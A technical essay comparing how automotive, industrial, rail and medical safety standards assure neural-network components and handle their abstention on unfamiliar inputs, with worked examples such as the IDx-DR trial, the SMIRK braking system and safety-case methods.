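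A manufacturer must describe its driving system's design domain, including where the system may drive, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, also quotes some broad duties, including that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that the system must detect and respond to relevant objects and events.

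Nobody could fully test a duty that broad. According to minutes collected in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), on the vehicle-regulation tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. The manufacturer therefore has to argue that failures on unfamiliar inputs are acceptably rare or harmless, and the UN forum provides no equivalent of the aviation table for looking up a class and a limit.

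The rules are more definite about what a car must do when it leaves its domain. They distinguish driving features that rely on a "fallback user", a person ready to take over, from features that don't. If that person doesn't respond, the car must reach a "mitigated risk condition" by itself. Under an earlier rule for motorway lane-keeping, UN Regulation No. 157, the driver normally has at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. The automation must keep driving competently during that time, in which a car at 130 km/h covers about 360 metres.

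In April 2026, SAE International proposed changing the guidance that accompanies the rules to remove the idea that a fallback user justifies a lower standard for the stop itself. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE reads the rules as requiring features with and without a fallback user to aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules after leaving the domain. A car that halts in the middle lane of a motorway would have trouble meeting that aim, even though J3016 would count the halt as a minimal risk condition.

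The domain belongs to a feature, not to the whole car. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to use the term "an ADS feature" consistently where the guidance deals with driving outside the domain. The distinction is useful because a car may have one feature for motorways and another for towns. At the motorway exit, the car leaves the first feature's domain and enters the second's, so it should not stop there.

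China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026 and will apply it to new vehicle types from July 2027. If the fallback user fails to take over, the car must carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes to do so, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

All these duties begin when the vehicle reaches the edge of its declared domain. A pedestrian with a wardrobe on a dry city street at noon breaks none of the declared conditions, so only the general duty to detect and respond applies, not the duty to stop safely on leaving the domain. An amendment proposed in June 2026 comes closer to covering such cases. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that manufacturers would describe how a feature responds to failures, whether by fallback operation, redundancy, different kinds of system or the removal of automated functions. But nothing has broken when a network misreads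 a strange image, so a manufacturer could leave that case out of its description unless the approval authority asked for it.

### Industry: a warning from before deep learning

The tables in IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general industrial standard, rate techniques by safety integrity level. Two rows of the software architecture table directly concern abstention and AI.

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
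|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graceful degradation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Artificial intelligence for fault correction | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |

The second row covers only software that uses AI to work out, during operation, how to respond to a fault, for example by choosing a new way to cool a reactor after a pump stops. Engineers often cite it as a ban on AI above SIL 1, but it doesn't cover a network that recognises people in a camera image. "Not recommended" means that developers who use the technique have to justify it to the assessor.

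The row applies quite well to a learned fallback. A network that chose what a machine should do after its main controller abstained would be correcting faults by AI. From SIL 2 upwards, the developers would need a good reason to use it instead of simply stopping the machine.

ISO and IEC addressed AI more fully in ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, which is a technical report and therefore contains guidance but no requirements. It notes that mature functional safety standards don't deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

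The report gives an example scheme that sorts uses of AI in two ways. One is by usage level, which describes what the AI does. The last column of the next table applies the levels to an invented factory cell where a robot arm works near people.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | In the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A network decides when to stop the arm |
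| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make decisions automatically | A network reports that a safety sensor is getting dirty |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | An AI tool helps to write the stop function |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions possible | An AI tool suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network plans the arm's movements, and a separate scanner stops it |
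| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A network counts finished parts |

The technology class describes how well existing methods can show that the AI is safe. In class I, developers can use existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards aren't enough, but developers can identify additional methods that fill the gap. In class III, developers can't identify methods that would fill it. One component can contain parts in different classes. For example, the program library that runs a neural network may be in class I, while the trained model is more likely to be in class II or III.

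For class II, developers assemble a suitable set of requirements for each usage level. For class III, no suitable methods were known when the report came out, except at level D, where isolation makes the question unimportant. The network must also stop learning before it enters service, except at level D.

Neither scale measures harm, so analysts still need a SIL for the safety function. A1 would apply equally to a network that protects fingers from bruising and one that protects a worker from a press. The scheme adds a reason to refuse a learned component, no matter how high a SIL its developers are willing to work to. A camera above a conveyor belt, with fixed lighting and one product, could plausibly be in class II. A camera on a robot that roams a building site receives far more unfamiliar inputs, and its developers may not be able to move it out of class III.

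A detector's level depends on what happens after it raises an alarm. If it stops the arm by itself, it is at A1. If it only supplies diagnostic information, it is at A2, but the Bureau of Indian Standards' text says the assessment can change depending on whether the diagnosis is critical to safety or a minor contribution among many. A technique can be at level C if it clearly provides extra risk reduction and its failure would not affect whether the risk is acceptable. The autoencoder in Collins Aerospace's taxiing aircraft, which could only allow a return to normal after a halt, would fit that description if the other monitors were enough without it.

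Level C isn't harmless, though, because a component outside the safety function can change how often the safety function has to act. Consider the chemical reactor from earlier, in which the pressure rises dangerously once in ten years and the shutdown system needs SIL 3. Suppose the operator installs a learned controller that saves energy but, on unfamiliar mixtures, lets the pressure rise once a year. The shutdown system may now fail on only

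$$P = \frac{1/20{,}000}{1} = \frac{1}{20{,}000}$$

of these occasions, which needs SIL 4. Nobody has given the network an integrity level, yet its failures on unfamiliar inputs have raised the level that the conventional protection needs.

These rules mostly treat abstention as a protection. The technical report's control and mitigation measures include detection mechanisms for switching and supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits. A SIL limits only dangerous failures, and analysts normally count an unnecessary stop as a safe failure, so a detector could needlessly stop the robot arm 50 times a day and still meet SIL 3.

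Workers don't tolerate needless stops for long. HVBG, then the federation of German industrial accident insurers, estimated in 2006 that over a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines had been bypassed, permanently or occasionally. Needless abstention can therefore lead to missed detection when workers bypass the sensor. An analyst can include this in the hazard analysis as foreseeable misuse, but the failure rates used to determine the SIL exclude it.

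ISO and IEC are developing a firmer document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification that can contain requirements. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* is to set out the requirements, a second part is to give guidance, and a third is to give examples of how to apply them. The committee registered the parts as new projects on 6 May 2024, and the catalogue lists the first as in development. BSI, the British standards body, says the scope hasn't changed from the original deliverable and includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, as the scanner protects people from the robot arm.

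### Rail: stopping is usually safe

Under the EN 50126 standards, railway engineers classify a hazard by how severe its consequences are and how often it occurs, then assign a safety integrity level (SIL) to the functions that control it. If an obstacle-detection network on a driverless train misses a car on a level crossing, the hazard is a collision, whatever the reason for the miss. Engineers therefore classify a failure on an unfamiliar input by its effect, as they do in aviation.

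A level is harder to obtain for the learned component. EN 50716 has been the European standard for railway software since 2023, when it replaced EN 50128 and a separate standard for software on trains. It sets requirements for software at five levels, from basic integrity to SIL 4. A supplier has to buy the standard to find its rating for each technique.

Researchers have often reproduced the ratings in EN 50128. They are stricter than the industrial ones.

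| Technique in EN 50128 | SIL 0 | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence for fault correction | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Graceful degradation | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Safety bag | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended |

These ratings come from the older standard, and EN 50716 may not have kept every row. Like IEC 61508-3, they cover AI that corrects faults and don't mention a network that detects obstacles. The rest of the standard is a bigger problem for such a network, because it assumes that developers can trace requirements down to the code. A supplier could still use the network outside the safety function, or at the lowest level, and have conventional equipment provide the protection.

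A safety bag, one such conventional protection, is a separate computer, built to a different specification, that checks the main computer's commands and blocks unsafe ones, much as a run-time monitor does on an aircraft. Austrian railways have used one since the late 1980s in ELEKTRA, an interlocking system that sets signals and points. Its safety bag was a rule-based expert system, which counted as artificial intelligence at the time. Engineers could read and check its rules, and it learned nothing from data, so that label was a poor guide to which software is hard to assure.

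Abstention has a better fallback in rail than in aviation, because a train can stop and signals keep other trains away from it. But a train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 0.8 metres per second squared needs over 1,200 metres to stop. If the camera abstains because mist limits its view to 200 metres, the train may not be able to stop before an obstacle just beyond that range.

Railways already have a degraded mode for poor information. When a signal fails, a driver may be allowed to continue "on sight", slowly enough to stop short of any obstacle. At 40 km/h, the same train stops in about 77 metres. This form of graceful degradation has a long service record. A driverless train could easily follow the same speed limit, but on-sight running also requires someone or something to see the track, and the camera needed for that has just abstained. The train would need another sensor or a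 remote driver, or it would have to wait.

Stopping isn't always safe either. If a fire breaks out on a train in a tunnel, it is often better for the train to continue to the next station, where passengers can get out. An analyst who grades every halt as harmless would miss this risk. Similarly, an analyst who considers only one robotaxi would miss the risk that 200 stopped robotaxis block an ambulance.

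### Medicine: assuming that the software will fail

The IEC 62304 classes suit learned components unusually well, because the manufacturer can assign a class without listing unfamiliar inputs or estimating a failure rate. Software that could seriously injure a patient is in class C, whether the cause is a bug or an unfamiliar image, unless something outside the software prevents the harm.

The same letter is both the severity class and the assurance level. It determines which development activities the manufacturer must carry out, and class C adds a detailed design for each unit of software. For a neural network, a detailed design describes the layers and the code but does little to explain why the network classifies one image as healthy and another as diseased. The class also sets no accuracy target, so a manufacturer could in principle follow the class C process faultlessly and produce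 a network that is right 60 per cent of the time.

Drafts of a second edition proposed replacing the three classes with two levels of process rigour. This change would remove some of the fine distinctions but wouldn't set an accuracy target.

Accuracy comes in through ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Manufacturers trace how a hazard could lead, through a sequence of events, to a situation in which somebody is exposed to it, and then to harm. They can split the probability of harm into two parts:

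$$P(\text{harm}) = P_1 \times P_2,$$

where *P*₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation arises and *P*₂ the probability that it then causes harm. If they can't estimate a probability, they can judge the risk from the possible consequences alone. Each manufacturer sets its own severity scale and its own limits of acceptability, so "serious" in one company's file may not match "serious" in another's.

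Abstention is another sequence of events in this analysis. The device gives no result, so the patient has to go elsewhere for a diagnosis, which some patients don't do.

### An eye test that can decline to answer

IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. In April 2018 it became the first device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a screening decision without a doctor interpreting the images. Clinic staff photograph both eyes, and the software reports that it has detected more than mild retinopathy, that it hasn't, or that the images aren't good enough to analyse.

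The main trial, which Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published in 2018, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. A specialist centre, which used better cameras and didn't see the software's results, produced a complete reference diagnosis for 852 of them. The software gave a result for 819 of these and no result for the other 33 (3.9 per cent), even though staff could retake the photographs and use drops to widen the pupils.

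The researchers reported separately that 96.1 per cent of patients had a result, and left the 33 without one out of the main accuracy figures. Among the 819 patients with a result, the software detected 173 of the 198 who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't. The next table shows how much the accuracy figures could change depending on how the 33 are counted. Its last three rows are extreme assumptions, not findings.

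| How to count the 33 patients without a result | Diseased patients detected | Healthy patients cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as in the main figures | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| All had the disease, and the device missed them | 74.9% | 89.5% |
| All had the disease, and a specialist saw them | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| All were healthy, and saw a specialist needlessly | 87.4% | 85.0% |

The second and third rows describe the same patients and the same output, and differ only in whether the fallback worked. A clinic can treat abstention as nearly as good as detection if it sends every patient without a result to an eye specialist and makes sure that they go, but if it tells them to come back next year, it has missed them.

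To compare the two risks roughly, suppose 10,000 patients use the device, disease is as common as in the trial, and three in ten patients without a result never see a specialist. About 390 patients get no result, of whom 94 have the disease and 28 go undiagnosed. The device wrongly clears about 290 other patients who have the disease. On these assumptions, missed detections leave about ten times as many patients undiagnosed as missing results do, so the manufacturer could reasonably make the software abstain more often if that prevented enough missed detections.

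Abstentions may be far more common in clinics than in trials. Emma Beede and colleagues studied a different retinopathy system, made by Google, in clinics in Thailand, and reported in 2020 that it rejected 21 per cent of 1,838 images in the first six months. Some rooms were too bright for good photographs. Even when nurses could see nothing wrong in a rejected image, they had to send the patient to a specialist, which for some patients meant a long journey and a day off work. The 21 per cent is a share of images, not patients, so it can't be compared directly with the 3.9 per cent. But the severity of "no result" evidently depends on where the nearest specialist is, which the manufacturer can't control.

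An image-quality check also doesn't detect unfamiliar inputs. A sharp photograph of an eye with some other disease may pass, and "no diabetic retinopathy detected" could then reassure a patient who needs treatment. IDx-DR deals with part of this problem outside the software. It isn't for people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision, floaters, or certain earlier eye conditions or treatments, and clinic staff have to ask about these before they take a photograph. Any nurse can use these questions to enforce the device's design domain, but the answers can't reveal an undiagnosed disease that has no symptoms yet.

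## Whether an assurance level is the right kind of claim

An assurance level describes how engineers developed a system, rather than whether the finished system will abstain when it receives an unfamiliar input. Regulators and researchers disagree about whether to extend the existing levels to learned components, define new levels, or have developers make a separate case for each system.

### Keeping the levels and changing the checklist

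EASA's learning assurance keeps the aviation levels and adds objectives for data and training. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that the levels can be kept because analysts who determine a SIL treat the control system as a black box, so it makes no difference to them whether it contains a neural network. Only the rules for checking that the system meets its SIL may have to change.

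Levels are also easy to compare and enforce. An aircraft maker can demand level A from every company that wants to supply a radio receiver, and a regulator can reject a receiver that reached only level C. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) defends SILs as established thresholds and criticises AI companies for departing from them.

The checklist behind each level would need a lot of new work. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) counted ISO 26262 as the only safety standard that allows AI, because the standard never mentions AI. But the software part of ISO 26262 lists 75 techniques for reducing risk, and Henriksson's *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (2023) reports that at ASIL D about two thirds of them either don't apply to machine learning or would need adapting.

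One of these techniques is fault injection, in which engineers corrupt a value and check that the program handles the error. Engineers learn almost nothing about the rest of a network by corrupting one of its millions of parameters. Henriksson suggests switching off random parts of the network while it processes the same image several times, and treating widely differing outputs as a sign of uncertainty. This measurement is useful, but it isn't equivalent to fault injection, which shows whether the software tolerates a fault.

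*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) discusses writing new tables of techniques for each kind of AI, with stricter techniques at higher SILs. For the tables to be fair, a SIL 3 technique for AI should work as well as a SIL 3 technique for ordinary software. The paper expresses doubt that anyone can show this in practice, since a SIL 4 function is allowed only one failure per 10,000 to 100,000 demands.

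The gap looks even wider in rail. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts the 80 to 99 per cent accuracy that AI models typically aim for with the SIL 4 limit of fewer than one hazard in 100 million hours. The two figures have different units, so comparing them requires converting accuracy into errors per hour. A network that is 99 per cent accurate and processes ten images a second makes 360 errors an hour. Most would last a tenth of a second and harm nobody, but the rest of the train would have to prevent all but one in 36 billion errors from becoming a hazard. A SIL for the whole function would still be meaningful, but it would provide very little information about the network.

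### Whether higher levels mean fewer failures

The case for extending the levels is stronger if they work for conventional software, and researchers disagree about that too. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) calls the effectiveness of established software safety methods "well-established". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) mentions "long-standing reservations" about SILs, but suggests that equivalent standards for the most capable AI models could be worth developing.

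There is little direct evidence. In 2003 Andy German, a British specialist in aircraft software, reported on an analysis of code from military aircraft. The analysts found no discernible difference between level A and level B code in the number of anomalies left. This is evidence against the view that level A code is 100 times less likely to fail than level B code, but only weakly, because few of the anomalies were dangerous and the two levels have nearly the same objectives. A comparison of levels A and D would reveal more.

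It is hard to tell from service records whether level A software fails less often than level B software, because failures are so rare. Suppose level A software fails dangerously once in a billion hours and level B software once in 100 million. If each kind flies 10 million hours a year, the expected wait for one failure is a century at level A and ten years at level B.

Defenders of levels can reply that the required work finds mistakes, even though a level doesn't predict a failure rate, and this is a good reason to keep levels as a minimum. But it gives little reason to assume that a level C detector will miss fewer unfamiliar images than a level D one, because no service record yet links any set of training rules to safe operation.

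### Levels that depend on how hard the task is

Existing levels rise with the possible harm but do not depend on the difficulty of the task. A network that reproduces a collision-avoidance table from a handful of numbers can need the same level as one that finds a runway in a camera image, although engineers can check the first network at every grid point in the table. *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert, Millet and colleagues, 2023) proposes an AI safety integrity level (AI-SIL) that accounts for task difficulty.

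Analysts first determine the ordinary SIL from the hazard. They then assess the complexity of the AI component's task by its input entropy (how varied and unpredictable the inputs are) and its output non-determinism (how far an input leaves the output undetermined). They combine this complexity with the SIL to get the AI-SIL. Engineers use the AI-SIL to choose development and verification measures, which are more demanding at higher levels.

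The usual measure of entropy in information theory shows how much difficulty can vary. If inputs occur with probabilities *p<sub>i</sub>*, their entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A switch with eight equally likely positions has an entropy of 3 bits. A camera that could produce any of a million equally likely scenes has about 20 bits, and real cameras produce far more scenes than that. Engineers would therefore treat two networks with the same SIL differently if one took its input from the switch and the other from the camera. They might test every input to the switch network, but need independently collected images, a second test team and a monitor for the camera network.

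The idea favours simple protection when applied to abstention. A detector for unfamiliar images can receive any image the camera produces, so its input entropy is at least as high as the network's. A program that compares two position estimates has few inputs and one correct answer for each. If both had to prevent the same accident, the detector would presumably need the more demanding measures. This agrees with the argument for putting a simple, carefully developed monitor behind a complex network.

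But entropy depends on the probabilities of the inputs, and nobody knows those probabilities for unforeseen inputs. A runway camera restricted to three airports in clear weather has fairly predictable inputs, but an unexpected object, such as a crane parked beside the runway, can still appear. Analysts could assign the highest complexity to anything that works outdoors, though most cameras would then be in the same category.

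New levels have the same problem as the old ones, since someone has to show that the measures for a high AI-SIL produce fewer failures. Their supporters can fairly say that ordinary levels also began as conventions and that engineers improved them with experience. But that took decades, and the software had requirements that people could trace to the code. The ISO/IEC technical report on functional safety and AI goes further in one respect by including a class of technology for which no suitable measures are known. A scheme of levels needs that option, because otherwise a developer could conclude that the strictest measures in the table are enough simply because they are the strictest.

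### Arguing the case for one system

Developers can instead use a safety case to argue that a particular system is safe enough for a specific use and environment. *Safety in AI systems*, from KAN, the German commission that deals with workplace safety standards, says that safety cases are generally considered suitable where there is too little experience of using a technology in safety-critical applications. Learned detectors are one such technology.

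UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, is built around a safety case. It lists topics that developers have to address and requires an independent assessment, but doesn't set a single acceptable accident rate. Developers also choose measurements that would show if a claim stopped being true once the vehicle was in service.

Researchers at the University of York wrote two guides, AMLAS and SACE. AMLAS covers the learned component in six stages, from setting its safety requirements through data, training and testing to putting it into the system. Developers who follow it produce 34 pieces of evidence. SACE covers the whole autonomous system and has a stage for operation outside the conditions the system was designed for. Anyone making an argument about abstention needs both guides, because a component can correctly withhold its output while the vehicle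 around it does something dangerous.

One example is the claim that the runway camera abstains safely on unfamiliar inputs, with the pilots landing by hand from 200 feet. The developers can divide this claim into subclaims. The evidence and doubts below are illustrative.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector recognises unfamiliar images | It misses 1 per cent of a test set | Aircraft may meet images unlike any in the test set |
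| The position disappears everywhere when the network abstains | Tests of the tracking software and autopilot | The software may keep sending the last good position |
| The crew can continue safely | Simulator trials at 1,000 feet | The pilots in the trials expected a failure |
| Needless abstentions are rare enough for crews to trust the warning | A year of flights in shadow mode | Airports may have changed their lights since then |
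| Many aircraft won't abstain at once, or can cope if they do | A study of traffic at the busiest airports | One repainted runway may affect every aircraft |

The last column comes from Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. In this method, a defeater is a reason why an argument might be wrong. Developers must search for and record defeaters. They can then refute a defeater with evidence, change the design or the claim, or accept it as a residual doubt and explain why. The assurance case is finished when no realistic new information would be expected to overturn the conclusion.

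The first row shows why this helps. Dietterich (2025) warns that the usual way of building learned systems doesn't guarantee that the data cover the design domain well, and that errors can be arbitrarily large if the system operates mostly in a poorly covered part. More images from the same airports wouldn't refute that doubt, so the developers have to weaken the subclaim. They might claim only that the system catches position errors of more than 20 metres by comparison with the radio beams.

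The new subclaim is easier to support, but it has its own defeater. On an approach to a closed runway whose beams are still on, the camera's position is correct and the comparison shows no error. The developers could add a check against the official notices that list closed runways. If some notices arrive late, a residual doubt remains, and the regulator can see it and decide whether it is acceptable. If the developers had claimed only that the detector has level C, the regulator would have seen none of this.

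### SMIRK, a published example

Few companies publish their safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* is unusual because the researchers released the whole case, the software and the data. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Its design domain is limited to a country road on a clear day, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

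When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether the image resembles the training data. Simple rules then reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. SMIRK brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

The researchers identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, though the driver can usually prevent the collision by braking. It might also brake for something that isn't a person. They considered this "ghost braking" less severe but almost impossible for the driver to counteract. The detector is meant to prevent ghost braking, and when it rejects an image, the car keeps going.

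The network alone produced too many false detections to meet its requirement, so the safety case depends on the detector. The next table gives results for test images that the developers hadn't used in training.

| | Requirement | Network alone | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

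With the detector, SMIRK meets both requirements, and the researchers conclude that it satisfies all the requirements. But within 80 metres, the detector removed 307 false detections and also added 2,762 images with a missed pedestrian, about nine for each false detection removed. About half of the network's original false detections were children whose outlines the network had drawn badly, and braking for them would have been right.

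In the published breakdown, 2,546 of the extra misses, or 92 per cent, are images of the only man in these test images, a construction worker. The training images contained no construction workers. The autoencoder probably worked as its designers intended and flagged him because he looked unlike the training data. When this system abstains needlessly, the vehicle drives towards a person in unfamiliar clothes.

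When SMIRK abstains, the driver is the fallback but gets no warning, because SMIRK runs in the background with no display. By design, once the detector has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it even if later images look normal. The designers turned the detector off for objects closer than 10 metres because its results there were "highly unreliable".

In the complete simulation, SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked for the spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids representing unfamiliar objects. The researchers repeated each scenario with small random changes and again reported success. Only eight of these runs involved the construction worker. If the detector wrongly rejected him once in 26 encounters, close to its rate on single images, it would still have a nearly three in four chance of making no such error in eight runs.

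The researchers claim a complete safety case for the learned component in this narrow domain. They don't claim the system is safe on a road, and they state that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. They exclude pedestrians who are sitting or lying down, and acknowledge that a simulator limits the value of their non-pedestrian examples, which are five plain shapes. An assessor can learn very little from these shapes about how the component would respond to deer, prams or plastic bags.

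Readers can find these weaknesses because the researchers published the evidence. An ASIL on the component would have hidden them. But the case has no independent standard for how well SMIRK should perform. The researchers took the requirement to recognise 93 per cent of pedestrians from a worked example in the AMLAS guide and then checked that it was achievable, but nobody derived it from an acceptable number of deaths.

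### Who checks the argument

Critics of safety cases worry that companies can choose their own targets. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that AI companies have redefined "safety case" so loosely that the technique no longer works. A company that chooses the claim, the evidence and the pass mark can always write a case that succeeds.

Even sincere developers tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but in his 2009 review Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. An independent adviser had supported the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that preparing the safety case carefully would have revealed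 the danger and prevented the accident.

He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, leaving them in the hands of people who know the aircraft, and calling them "risk cases" so that their writers would look for risk. Recorded defeaters serve the same purpose, but they help only if somebody has a reason to find good ones, since a team can list only doubts that it already knows how to answer.

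Independence is hard to arrange for a new technology because the people who understand it often work together. For SMIRK, engineers from one company led the development and engineers from another led the verification, but both companies belonged to the same project. The reviewers who inspected the requirements also came from the organisations that wrote the paper. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but a regulator would want an assessor with nothing to gain from a positive result.

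An assessor also has to use judgment when assigning an assurance level, to decide whether the hazard analysis is right and whether the tests are good enough. But the assessor has less freedom than when judging an argument, because some requirements, such as that the tests run every statement in the code, can be checked as fact. Two experienced people can read the same argument about unfamiliar images and reach opposite conclusions.

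Some researchers try to reduce this disagreement by calculating confidence. Suppose an argument needs all of its subclaims, and *c<sub>i</sub>* is the confidence in subclaim *i*. Even if the doubts are related in the worst possible way, the confidence in the whole argument is at least

$$1-\sum_i (1-c_i).$$

With five subclaims at 95 per cent confidence each, the guaranteed confidence in the overall claim is only 75 per cent. To guarantee 99 per cent, the average doubt about each subclaim can be no more than 0.2 per cent. The formula is sound, but its inputs are usually somebody's opinion. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed methods of calculating confidence in safety arguments and showed that these methods can give implausible results.

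Recent work puts more weight on why the evidence should count. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), which recommends Assurance 2.0, raises the concern that methods for assuring AI lack theories that would adequately support claims about behaviour. A theory here is a general reason why a kind of evidence supports a kind of claim. Conformal prediction has such a theory, provided the new inputs are exchangeable with the old, but there is none for inferring from a good benchmark score that a detector will catch what nobody has foreseen. The paper adds that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that everyday techniques don't scale up to provide it.

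In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that very high confidence in a component requires a thorough understanding of how it works inside as well as testing, and they consider such understanding infeasible for learned components. They would rather guard learned components with simpler systems, but accept that this is difficult for perception, so a safety case for a camera may still have to rely on some learned parts.

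A safety case can be used together with levels, and ISO 26262 already requires one alongside its ASILs. For the runway camera, level A development would be good evidence that the comparison with the radio beams applies its 20-metre limit correctly, but poor evidence that the detector recognises a closed runway. The case can use the level to support the first claim and leave the second open to challenge.

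Kläs and colleagues also propose a case with two separate arguments, one showing that the failure probability meets a fixed numerical target and one showing that developers have reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable. In their stop-sign example, the first argument alone would require fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 representative test images. The second matters when the target is easy to meet, because developers could otherwise leave obvious, easily fixed faults in the system. An externally set target would have filled the gap in SMIRK's case, although it could cover only the inputs that the tests represent.

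The argument also has to stay true after approval. Hodge and colleagues want the system to keep checking its requirements during operation and to log any violation that would invalidate the safety case. If SMIRK rejected even one construction worker on a real road, that would be such a violation. To log it, the car would need some other way to detect the person.
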